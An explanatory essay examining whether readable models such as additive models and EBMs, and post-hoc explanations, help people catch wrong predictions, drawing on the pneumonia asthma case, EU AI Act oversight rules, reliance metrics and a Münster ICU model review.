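# Do intelligible models and AI explanations help people catch wrong decisions?

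## The question, and how catching an error is measured

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to make a model's output understandable to people. A model here is a program that has learned from past cases how to make a prediction from the facts of a new one, such as a patient's risk of dying or the price of a flat. Many models are black boxes, either because outsiders cannot see the calculation or because it is too complex for a person to follow. A common justification for making models understandable is that people who can see how a model reaches its output will notice when the output is wrong. That could be false even if every explanation is accurate, because it depends on what people do with the explanations. Testing it therefore requires experiments with people.

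People in quite different roles rely on the claim that intelligible models help catch wrong decisions. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach give several examples in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*. Developers want to understand a model so they can find its bugs. Lenders must explain credit decisions by law, and mostly use models simple enough to understand without a separate explanation. School administrators might have trusted a teacher-rating system less if they could have seen that it used only pupils' test scores. An explanation that suits one person may be of little use to another. A rejected borrower, for example, wants to know what to change, but that information doesn't help a developer much with debugging.

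There are two common ways to help people understand a model's output. One is to use an intelligible (or "interpretable") model, whose whole calculation a person can read. Examples are a short linear formula and an additive model, which adds up a separate contribution for each input. The other is to keep a black-box model, whose calculation people can't readily follow, and use a separate method after training to produce a post-hoc explanation of its output. A common form is the feature attribution, which gives each input a score for its part in one prediction. Wortman Vaughan and Wallach warn that post-hoc explanations may or may not reflect what the model really does, and that some methods give dissimilar explanations for similar predictions on similar cases. They also point to many tasks on which simple models are nearly as accurate as complex ones, so using a readable model need not sacrifice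 much accuracy.

### A law that depends on the answer

The European Union's AI Act includes something close to this claim in its requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include systems for hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, detect anomalies, interpret its output correctly with the help of available interpretation tools, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation. The article also says they should "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, though this is a much weaker requirement than being free of the bias. The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* adds that the Act's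 focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias.

These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since July 2026, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note that its staff have since updated, gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The core requirements did not change, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

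There is no settled way for an inspector to establish that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range from simple checklists to expensive empirical tests. A checklist can confirm that an explanation appears on the screen, but finding out whether people notice wrong outputs requires showing them some.

While the AI Act was still a proposal, Green (2021) objected to this whole family of rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and concluded that they assume an ability to oversee algorithms that nobody has shown people to have. The more demanding policies call for "meaningful" oversight by a person who is allowed to override the algorithm, understands it, and doesn't rely on it too heavily. Judges in the United States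 can already override risk scores, and Green cites evidence that they often do so to detain defendants whom the algorithm would have released. Police in London judged a live face recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Explanations are meant to help with understanding, but Green cites experiments in which they failed to help people use predictions, and others in which they increased trust in wrong predictions.

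He also expects trouble because an agency adopts an algorithm that predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. Having a human reviewer also reassures people that a flawed algorithm is safe to use, and gives the agency and the vendor someone to blame.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions that staff using a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County overrode many of its errors, and he calls the upper limit of human oversight an open empirical question. He argues that the burden of proof should shift to agencies, which should produce evidence that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

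### Two kinds of error

Green uses "oversight" to mean judging one specific decision when the algorithm delivers it. People can also catch faults before anyone uses the model, and the errors to look for in these two tasks need separate names. A systematic error is a pattern the model has learned that makes it misjudge a whole group of cases. A single-case error is a wrong output on one case, whatever its cause.

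Suppose a bank's model has learned to treat a blank in the field for past defaults as a clean record. That is a systematic error, and an analyst who reads the model can find it without looking at any applicant's case. Now suppose the model is sound, but a clerk has typed an extra zero in one applicant's income. The explanation will show that income counted strongly in the applicant's favour, as it should for an income of that size, so only a reader who knows or suspects the true figure has a reason to object. Many single-case errors don't offer even that clue. A model that is right 80% of the time may have no flaw that anyone could fix using the data at hand, and its reasons on the cases it gets wrong may look just like its reasons on the others.

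The readers also differ, as does the time they have. A developer or senior specialist can spend days comparing one model with what she knows of the field and going back to the data, while a user has to decide a single case with others waiting. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. Faas and colleagues also adopt a list of what an effective overseer needs: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control, and the motivation to do the job well. An explanation can supply some of the knowledge, but it is hard to see how it would supply the other three.

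Finding systematic errors and catching errors in single cases also require different evidence. One well-documented discovery is enough to prove that reading a model can expose a systematic error, but it doesn't show how often readers miss such errors. To study single-case errors, researchers need many cases with known answers and a comparison group that gets the same advice without the explanation. They also have to count how often people reject good advice as well as bad.

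### Counting what people accept and reject

Researchers call accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong overreliance, and rejecting it when it is right underreliance. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice, case by case. Complementary performance means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. Raees and Papangelis (2026) explain in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, that high accuracy doesn't establish appropriate reliance, because someone who accepts everything from an accurate system will score well without telling good advice from bad.

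These measures can give different results. In an invented example, an AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person sees its advice each time and overrides 10 of the 20 wrong answers and 12 of the 80 right ones.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrides the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (80 cases) | 68, final answer right | 12, final answer wrong (underreliance) |
| AI wrong (20 cases) | 10, final answer wrong (overreliance) | 10, final answer right |

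The person has caught half the errors, but the final answers are right in 68 + 10 = 78 cases, and always following the AI would have given 80. If the person alone would have got 70 right, working with the AI is better than working alone but slightly worse than using the AI's answers unchanged, so there is no complementary performance.

This person does have some ability to tell good advice from bad. Someone who overrode 22 answers at random would expect to hit between 4 and 5 of the wrong ones, and this person hit 10. The trouble is that right answers are four times as common as wrong ones, so even a modest rate of false alarms eats up the gain. In general, let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $c$ the share of its errors that the person catches, and $f$ the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides. In yes-or-no cases the joint accuracy is

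$$a(1-f) + (1-a)c,$$

and this exceeds $a$ only if

$$\frac{c}{f} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

With an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person's overrides raise accuracy only if the person is more than 4 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. In the example the ratio is 0.50 to 0.15, or about 3.3, which is below that threshold. By this standard, improving the AI makes the overseer's job harder. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the threshold rises to 19, so a person who catches half the errors must overturn fewer than one in 38 right answers.

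Accuracy may be the wrong standard, though, because it treats every mistake as equally bad. If the AI's errors would send sick patients home, while the person's false alarms would only keep patients in hospital overnight, 10 catches could easily outweigh 12 false alarms. And when there are more than two possible answers, a person can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. It seems best to consider the share of errors caught and the final accuracy together.

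### Why some studies ask for an answer first

Researchers can't tell from a final answer alone whether a person who agrees with wrong advice gave up a correct view or already held the wrong one. To find out, they can ask for an answer before showing the advice and then let the person revise it. Of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 did this.

von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, used this procedure with a tool that helps people distinguish colds, influenza and dengue fever. When the first answer and the advice agree, they point out, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI, so those cases don't count. The remaining ones fall under a scheme they take from Schemmer and colleagues:

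- If the person starts out right and the advice is wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and switching is overreliance.
- If the person starts out wrong and the advice is right, switching is correct AI reliance and keeping the answer is incorrect self-reliance.

Overreliance is defined more narrowly here than above. Suppose the person in the 100-case example had already answered 6 of the 10 uncaught cases wrongly before seeing any advice. She then switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in only 4 cases. The same behaviour counts as 10 instances of overreliance under the earlier definition but only 4 under this one, so readers comparing rates across papers have to check which definition each paper used.

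Asking for a first answer also changes how people behave. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, discuss an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided best when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the system's recommendation. A person whose own answer conflicts with the advice has a reason to think about it. People may therefore decide better in such studies than in an office where the advice is on the screen from the start.

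### Why trust ratings won't do

Asking people whether they trust a system, or whether they found its explanations helpful, is much easier than counting their mistakes. Another shortcut is the proxy task, in which participants predict what the AI will decide instead of making the decision themselves. Buçinca and colleagues tested both shortcuts with 24 photographs of meals and a question about whether fat made up more than a given percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI explained its answers either by showing four photographs of meals it treated as similar or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised.

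In the proxy task, 183 participants saw the true fat content and guessed the AI's decision. Of these, 58% placed more trust in the version that showed similar meals, and 62% preferred it. In another experiment, 102 participants did the actual task of judging the meals, and 65 of them saw advice with explanations. In this group, 65% placed more trust in the version with ingredient lists, and 63% preferred it. Yet when the advice was wrong, participants gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% of the time with the ingredient lists. When the advice was right, the difference was small and not significant. Preferences in the proxy task therefore did not match those in the actual task, where participants favoured the version with which they caught fewer errors.

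The researchers suspect that effort explains the pattern. People have to study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, but when judging a meal they can skip it and take the advice. Participants in the proxy task had rated the ingredient lists as more demanding, and people in the actual task may have accepted the advice to avoid the work. The experiments did not test this directly.

The study is better evidence about measurement than about whether explanations help people catch errors. Its figures for wrong advice compare the two kinds of explanation only with each other, not with unexplained advice. Overall accuracy rose from 68% with unexplained advice to 74% with explanations. But the simulated AI was right 75% of the time in the proxy task, and if it was equally accurate in the actual task, people with explanations did about as well as they would have by always agreeing with it.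 The participants were online workers with little skill at the task, since those without an AI got only 46% right on a yes-or-no question. The finding about measurement looks fairly solid, because Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The researchers also watched 11 people do the actual task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as people had in the proxy task. The researchers guess that having to talk about the explanations made participants pay attention to them.

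## The pneumonia model that scored asthma patients as low risk

Probably the best-known case of people finding a systematic error by reading a model comes from a medical project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how several institutions jointly tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. They planned to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the rest as outpatients. This would save money and be safer for the low-risk patients, because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems.

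The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which are black boxes. The researchers compared them with logistic regression, a standard formula that gives each input one fixed weight. They used the AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. On one dataset, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. On another, the neural network was ahead by about 0.02.

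The team was also testing a program that learns if-then rules. The rules predicted less accurately than the networks, but anyone could read them. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. Caruana (2017), who worked on the project, recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the team took this rule to the doctors at the next meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to admit these patients immediately, often straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that fewer of them died. People with asthma may also notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier.

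The rule therefore described the data correctly, but it was dangerous to use for deciding who needed hospital care. A model that had learned it might have recommended treating asthmatics as outpatients, without the care that was keeping them alive. Testing the model's accuracy on past patients wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care.

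Whether the pattern is an error depends on what the model is for. Caruana gives the example of an insurer that wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get. A lower risk for asthmatics is correct for that purpose, and removing it would make the forecasts worse. To judge a model, a reader therefore needs to know which decision it will inform as well as what it has learned.

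The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthmatics or dropping the asthma feature. But they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get especially intensive treatment, which would make pregnancy appear to lower risk. So the team used logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but only as a single negative weight, which they could set to zero or make positive.

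The team found a problem in the data by reading an intelligible model, and inferred that the neural network had learned it too, though nobody had seen it there. They could have tested this by entering the same patient into the network twice, once with asthma and once without. That test works on any black box, but only someone who already suspects asthma would think of running it.

### How an additive model works

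Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the pneumonia datasets with a kind of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. A generalized additive model, or GAM, has the form

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Here $y$ is the outcome, which is 1 if the patient died and 0 otherwise, and $E[y]$ is its expected value, which is the same thing as the predicted probability of death. The symbol $x_j$ stands for the patient's value on feature $j$, such as age. The shape function $f_j$ is a curve that shows how much this feature adds to the score at each of its values, and $\beta_0$ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. The link function $g$ converts a probability into a scale on which contributions can be added. For a yes-or-no outcome this is usually the log-odds, $g(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and a total score $s$ converts back into a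 probability through

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

Logistic regression is the special case in which every $f_j$ is a straight line.

A GAM can't represent an effect that depends on two features together. In the pneumonia data, for example, cancer raised the risk most among the youngest patients. A GA2M therefore adds some terms for pairs:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{(i,j)\in P} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

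$P$ is a short list of feature pairs, and $f_{ij}$ gives a number for each combination of the two features' values. A reader can view each $f_{ij}$ as a heat map, with one feature along each axis.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used version of this model that comes with InterpretML, an open-source software package. Caruana and colleagues describe the main steps of the fitting, and Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe the EBM's version in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. In outline, it goes like this:

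1. Start with the baseline alone and set every curve to zero.
2. Take one feature and work out how far the current prediction is from the true outcome for each patient. Fit a shallow decision tree to these errors using only that feature. The tree cuts the feature's range into a few pieces and gives each piece a number. Add a small fraction of the result to the feature's curve.
3. Do the same for the next feature, go through all of them in turn, and repeat the cycle many times. No tree uses more than one feature, so all the trees for age add up to a single curve for age.
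4. Look for pairs of features that help to predict the errors that remain. Rank the pairs and keep the best $k$, choosing $k$ by testing on patients left out of the fitting.
5. Repeat the procedure on different random samples of the patients and average the resulting curves. This is known as bagging. It makes the curves more stable, and the spread between samples gives a rough error bar.
6. Shift each curve so that its average over the training patients is zero, and adjust the baseline to compensate. A person can then delete a term without changing the average score.

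The finished model is a set of lookup tables. To predict a patient's risk, the software looks up one number for each term and adds them, so a list of these numbers shows exactly how the software calculated the prediction.

### What the 2015 model contained

The dataset covered 14,199 pneumonia patients, of whom 10.86% died. It recorded 46 features for each patient, including medical history, measurements such as heart rate, laboratory results and chest X-ray findings. Caruana and colleagues trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They also trained and tested models on a much larger hospital dataset to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days of discharge.

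| Model | AUC, pneumonia deaths | AUC, readmission within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (black box) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| GAM | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| GA2M | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive models did at least as well as the black boxes on pneumonia, though all the models scored within 0.02 of each other. The comparison leaves out the old neural networks, but they had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which would put them roughly level with the GA2M. Part of the GA2M's advantage over logistic regression came from its flexible curves. Medical experts had divided age and other measurements into ranges for the logistic regression, and the GA2M lost about 0.01 when it had to use the same ranges.

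The pneumonia GA2M had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 for pairs of features. Asthma lowered the predicted risk, as the researchers expected. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered it, two patterns the rule learner had not picked up in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspected that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier and more intensively, and said they would remove or edit both terms if further investigation confirmed this. Caruana's 2017 account also mentions heart disease. He believes the neural networks had learned these patterns too. If so, the team was right to worry that the networks had learned other such patterns besides the asthma one.

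Another curve, for heart rate, revealed a quirk in how the hospitals had recorded their data. Predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates but hardly varied between 40 and 120. The researchers found that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. For 91% of patients the recorded rate was 0, apparently because staff entered 0 when the heart rate was normal or they hadn't measured it. If the model had been given an actual heart rate of 75, it would have used a part of the curve based on no patient data.

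An illustrative calculation shows how one term can change a decision. Suppose the baseline is −2.1 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a risk of about 11%. An 86-year-old patient gets +0.35 for age, which is about what the real model adds, and −0.3 for asthma, which is an invented figure. All other terms are zero. The total is

$$-2.1 + 0.35 - 0.3 = -2.05, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{2.05}} \approx 11.4\%.$$

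If the hospital admits everyone with a risk of at least 12%, this patient goes home. With the asthma term set to zero, the score is −1.75 and the risk is 14.8%, so the hospital admits her. If a doctor instead redraws the term so that asthma adds 0.3, the risk is 19.0%.

The data can't show which of the last two versions is better, because nearly all the asthmatics in the records presumably received prompt care, and there is little evidence of what happens to those who don't. Setting the term to zero treats asthma as harmless, which the doctors didn't believe, and any positive value has to come from medical knowledge outside the dataset. As another repair, Weld and Bansal (2018) suggest in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, then retraining. The new feature might absorb the effect of good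 care and leave asthma with a positive term. Caruana warns against just deleting asthma from the data, because after retraining, other features correlated with asthma could take over the pattern, making it harder to see.

### How much the case proves

The case shows that reading a model can expose a systematic error that accuracy tests miss. But the people who built the 2015 model also wrote the report on it, and they already knew about the asthma problem. They had no comparison group, such as doctors looking for flaws with only summary statistics or a black box. They also didn't report how an edited model performed. The chest-pain and lung-disease terms are better evidence that additive models help, because nobody had noticed those patterns before, but the researchers only suspected what explained them.

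Finding the asthma pattern may not have required a model. The original rule compares asthmatics with pneumonia patients in general, so a table of death rates by medical history should also have shown it. The advantage of a readable model is that it shows the reader how every feature relates to risk, taking the other features into account.

The asthma flaw was also easy to notice because the effect ran in the wrong direction. Caruana says nobody needs medical training to question it. If intensive treatment had instead halved the effect of cancer on the death rate, the cancer term would still have been positive, as everyone expects, and I doubt many readers would have objected that it was too small. But the model would have underestimated the danger of sending cancer patients home.

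A model can also be too large to check in full. The readmission dataset had 3,956 features and the model had more than 4,000 terms, so Caruana and colleagues did not try to examine them all. They looked at three patients and the six terms that added most to each one's risk. For a patient with a 93% predicted chance of readmission, the top term was a total of 40 hospital stays, followed by 19 stays in the past year. This list is easy to follow, but nobody tested whether one like it helps a doctor spot a wrong prediction. For large models, Caruana and colleagues recommend sorting the terms by importance, for example by how much accuracy falls without each one. A dangerous term for a rare condition could rank low by that measure because it affects so few patients. They also mention sorting by the largest effect on any single patient, which would help with this problem.

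Readers can also find meaning in a curve where there is none. The pneumonia curve for age drops after 100. Caruana and colleagues thought the drop probably wasn't real, since the data contained very few patients over 95 and the error bars were wide. Weld and Bansal reprinted the same curve and suggested that doctors might treat patients more aggressively once they reach 100. Both readings are plausible, and the curve alone can't decide between them. (Jumps at round numbers do sometimes reflect how doctors treat people, and later work has used them to look for bad treatment rules.)

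### Different curves, same predictions

Even a perfectly drawn curve may be only one of several that fit the data equally well. Suppose two features always have the same value, $x$, and together they should add $2x$ to the score. A model can divide this sum between them in any way it likes:

| First curve | Second curve | Total when both features equal $x$ | Total if the first is 1 and the second is 0 |
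|---|---|---|---|
| $2x$ | $0$ | $2x$ | 2 |
| $x$ | $x$ | $2x$ | 1 |
| $3x$ | $-x$ | $2x$ | 3 |

All three versions make identical predictions on the data, so no accuracy test can distinguish them. But a reader would conclude from the first version that the second feature is irrelevant, from the next that it raises risk, and from the last that it lowers risk. If the features ever stop varying together in use, the predictions will differ too, as the last column shows.

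Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) make this the centre of their critique, *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. Statisticians call such curves non-identifiable, meaning that the data do not determine them. One form of the problem is harmless. Adding a constant to one curve and subtracting it from another changes nothing, and centring every curve at zero removes the ambiguity. The harder form arises when some function of one feature is close to a sum of functions of the others:

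$$h_i(x_i) \approx \sum_{j \neq i} h_j(x_j).$$

One can then add any multiple of $h_i$ to the curve for feature $i$, subtract the same multiple of each $h_j$ from the other curves, and get almost the same predictions. Statisticians call this concurvity and were already worried about it in the 1980s.

Zhang and colleagues use invented data to show that a model can rely on the wrong feature and still predict almost as well. The outcome depends directly on three of seven features, one of which is almost exactly the square of a fourth. They fitted additive models whose curves are small neural networks. The typical prediction error was 0.528 with the right three features and 0.539 when the fourth feature replaced the one that is nearly its square. Results varied by about 0.01 from run to run, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer the model with the right features. Penalising overlap between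 the curves doesn't solve this, because the method chooses arbitrarily between two identical features. Zhang and colleagues recommend showing experts a collection of equally good models instead of a single one.

The examples are artificial, and real features are rarely identical. EBMs also train on one feature at a time in small steps, which Liyanage and Thayasivam say reduces the effects of correlation. With two identical features, this should divide the effect roughly equally, as in the middle row of the table. That split is more stable but not necessarily correct, and it may make a flaw harder to find and fix. The pneumonia data include wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma. If those terms account for part of the asthma effect, the asthma term will look less alarming than it should, and setting it to zero will leave the rest of the effect in the model.

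The rule learner, the logistic regression and the GA2M all found the asthma pattern, so it is unlikely to be an accident of how one model divided credit among the features. Only the GA2M provides evidence for the chest-pain and lung-disease terms. Caruana and colleagues warned that the curves show correlations, and that some would change if one retrained the model with features added or removed.

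A curve might also look different, by chance, if the hospital collected a new set of patients and fitted the model again. The error bars in the 2015 paper, which it calls "pseudo-errorbars", came from the spread across 100 rounds of bagging. Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, propose a better-founded method. They average the trees instead of adding them up as an ordinary EBM does. This lets them prove how the curves vary with the sample and calculate confidence intervals without refitting the model hundreds of times.

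In simulations with 1,000 cases and 5 to 20 features, 95% intervals from the usual refitting method contained the right value only 29% to 51% of the time, while the new method's intervals did so about 95% of the time. These figures probably exaggerate the difference. They are for the model's whole output, not single curves, and the new intervals are almost exactly as wide as a 95% range for individual outcomes would need to be. Refitting captures only the uncertainty in the average prediction, so it would do badly on a test against individual outcomes even if it worked as intended. The new method also had larger prediction errors in these simulations.

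The method currently covers only numerical outcomes and models without pair terms, so it would not apply to the pneumonia GA2M. Its guarantees also require that no two features behave almost identically, so it does not solve the problem of the three splits. Better intervals would not have exposed the asthma flaw, because more patients from the same hospitals would have narrowed the interval around the asthma term while the term stayed negative.

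### What readability costs in accuracy

If readable models were much less accurate, catching their flaws might not be worth the extra mistakes. The 2015 results suggested that readable models lose almost no accuracy on medical data. More recent comparisons on tabular data are less favourable to them on average.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark with a public leaderboard, from 51 datasets picked by hand out of 1,053. Its first 16 models included the EBM. The benchmark rates models with Elo scores, as in chess, so a model with a 400-point lead should win about 10 comparisons out of 11. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a company's report on its own model, reproduces a later version of the leaderboard with 99 entries. The last column below shows how much lower the best method's error is than the listed method's, averaged over the datasets. *TabPFN-3*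 (2026), a technical report on another model, explains this measure.

| Method | Elo | How much lower the best method's error is |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model, default settings) | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,336 | 18% |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,220 | 21% |
| Random forest (tuned) | 1,138 | 23% |

By these ratings, XGBoost should beat the EBM on about two datasets in three, but judging by the last column, the difference in error is usually modest. The EBM does somewhat better than the random forest. The leading tabular foundation models do much better than all three. These models are black boxes that train on a huge number of other tables, many of them synthetic, and then predict from a new table without further training. One of them, Kumo-Tabular, should beat the EBM on nearly every dataset in the benchmark.

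But an average over 51 datasets is a poor guide to any particular one. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an EBM and XGBoost both scored 0.8430 on 88,413 people, and TabICL, a foundation model, scored 0.8440. The EBM took a tenth of a second to make predictions for everyone, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. Additive models should lose the most accuracy where the outcome depends on several features in combination. Fang and colleagues found this on three public datasets, where EBMs did worse than random forests and boosted trees but better than a linear model. It makes sense to fit both kinds of model to the data at hand and measure the gap.

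Such a comparison still has the weakness that the pneumonia team ran into. TabArena uses only datasets that can fairly be split at random into training and test cases, so a model scores higher for reproducing any pattern found in both sets, including one like the asthma pattern. A hospital could also keep the more accurate black box and train an additive model beside it to look for problems in the data, which is roughly how the rule learner was used in the 1990s. But the two models may learn different things, and the rule learner missed chest pain and lung disease.

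## Doctors and data scientists inspect additive models

The people who found the flaws in the 2015 pneumonia model had built it, and they knew about the asthma term before they started. Most organisations that adopt an additive model would have to rely on readers without that advantage. Two groups of researchers have studied such readers. In one study, doctors at a German hospital removed about a fifth of a model's terms, while in the other, data scientists at a technology company mostly missed the problems that the researchers had planted.

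### A four-hour review in Münster

Patients who leave intensive care too early sometimes have to come back, and those who come back tend to do worse. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) fitted an EBM to predict which patients at the University Hospital Münster would return or die within three days of leaving intensive care. They had records of 15,589 stays, and after 5.7% of them the patient returned or died within that time.

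The records contained 169 usable variables, such as blood pressure and the drugs given. An EBM can't take a series of measurements as input, so the researchers turned each series into 15 features: the median, minimum, maximum, spread and trend over three periods before discharge. With the other variables, this made 1,423 features. That was too many curves for people to check, so a program selected the 80 features that affected the predictions most and then added 5 terms for pairs of features.

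A senior physician from the intensive care units, a senior physician in charge of the department's data systems, and the model's developer reviewed the 85 terms together. They had agreed beforehand on four faults to look for. For each term, they decided what it showed, then whether it had any of the faults, and then whether the fault was bad enough to remove the term. The review took four hours, or about three minutes per term.

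| Fault | Terms with the fault | Terms removed because of it |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduces an unfair difference in care | 0 | 0 |
| Reflects an accident of how the hospital produced the data | 8 | 6 |
| Contradicts medical knowledge | 13 | 6 |
| Nobody can tell what it means | 17 | 10 |

Some terms had more than one fault. In all, the team found faults in 33 terms and removed 18 of them, which left 67 terms in the model.

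The reviewers' most convincing finding concerned the partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The model lowered the predicted risk for patients whose highest value in the last three days was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The team recognised that this pattern came from the way the hospital used to run the test on heart surgery patients. The procedure had changed in 2019, so the pattern wouldn't hold for new patients. They removed all five curves based on the test. Recognising the cause took knowledge of the hospital's own procedures, which general medical training wouldn't provide. But the reviewers noticed the change by looking at histograms of the patients' values. Someone who had plotted the raw data year by year might have found it without any model, although apparently nobody had raised it before the review.

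The haematocrit curve is an example of a clash with medical knowledge. Haematocrit is the share of the blood's volume that red cells make up, and doctors expect risk to rise as it falls. The model raised the risk for values between about 25% and 28.5% but lowered it for values just below that range as well as just above it. (The paper presents this curve as one that the team removed, but its full list of terms still has it in the final model.)

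The five pair terms had the largest effects on the model's predictions, but all five failed because the doctors couldn't interpret them. One combined age with the three-day spread of base excess, a measure of the blood's acidity. The doctors could see which combinations raised the predicted risk, but they never think about patients in terms of those combinations and couldn't say what they meant for care.

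The absence of unfair terms is weak evidence that the model was fair, because the selection program had already dropped sex and route of admission, where a reader might look for unequal treatment. Hegselmann and colleagues acknowledge that automatic selection may have removed important confounders and so left reviewers unable to notice a problem.

### What the review did to accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy on recent patients left out of the fitting. Because so few patients come back, they relied mainly on the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged patients who return or die, and the measure averages it over all thresholds for flagging. Flagging at random would score about 0.06. They also reported the ordinary AUC.

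| Model | Precision-recall area | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EBM with all 1,423 features | 0.151 | 0.652 |
| EBM with 80 single-feature curves | 0.130 | 0.681 |
| The same with 5 pair terms added | 0.113 | 0.646 |
| After the review (67 curves) | 0.119 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees (black box) | 0.123 | 0.665 |

Hegselmann and colleagues say that the review improved performance on these patients. The model with the 67 curves left after the review did score higher than the one with the 85 terms that the team inspected, but a model with 80 curves and no pair terms had already done at least as well. The improvement therefore probably came from removing the pair terms. An ordinary accuracy test would have caught those too, since scores fell when the researchers added them. Removing the 13 curves did not change the AUC and may have slightly lowered the precision-recall area. Most of these differences are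 no larger than the variation between repeated fits, which was about 0.02 to 0.03.

Removing a fifth of the terms hurt performance little, if at all, but the figures don't show that the remaining model was more correct. The model was also weak, regardless of who had checked it. To catch half of the patients who would return or die, the hospital would have to flag nine patients for every one it caught.

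### Where the doctors struggled

The reviewers' comments suggest that a second team would have removed different terms. Most curves looked odd in some way, and the team decided to remove a term only if a fault was clear and affected many patients. Hegselmann and colleagues call this rule vague and expect different reviewers to disagree often.

The doctors also found it hard to think about one feature at a time, because at the bedside they combine many measurements with the patient's history. The way the researchers had built the features made this harder, since body temperature alone had four curves, two of which the team removed. An additive model can split an effect arbitrarily among such similar features, so a strange bump in one curve may cancel a dip in another. A reviewer who judges the curves separately could then delete one of a pair that made sense together.

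More worryingly, the team noticed that they tended to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and that they were more inclined to trust that the model had found something real when they couldn't interpret a curve. This second habit made the least readable terms harder to reject. The researchers suggest letting doctors choose features they understand before anyone fits the model.

### Editing a curve instead of deleting it

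Deleting a term is a crude repair if most of its curve is sensible. Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability, Then What?*, present GAM Changer, a free tool for redrawing part of a curve in a web browser. The user selects a stretch of the curve and can then:

- drag it up or down
- replace it with a straight line or a few even steps
- level it to the value at its left end, its right end or its average
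- set it to zero, which removes its effect
- force it to rise or fall steadily

The last edit uses a method called isotonic regression. The software divides a feature's range into bins, and bin $b$ has a score $s_b$ and contains $n_b$ patients. To make the curve rise, the tool looks for new scores $s'_b$ that never decrease and that stay as close as possible to the old ones:

$$\min \sum_b n_b\,(s'_b - s_b)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s'_1 \le s'_2 \le s'_3 \le \dots$$

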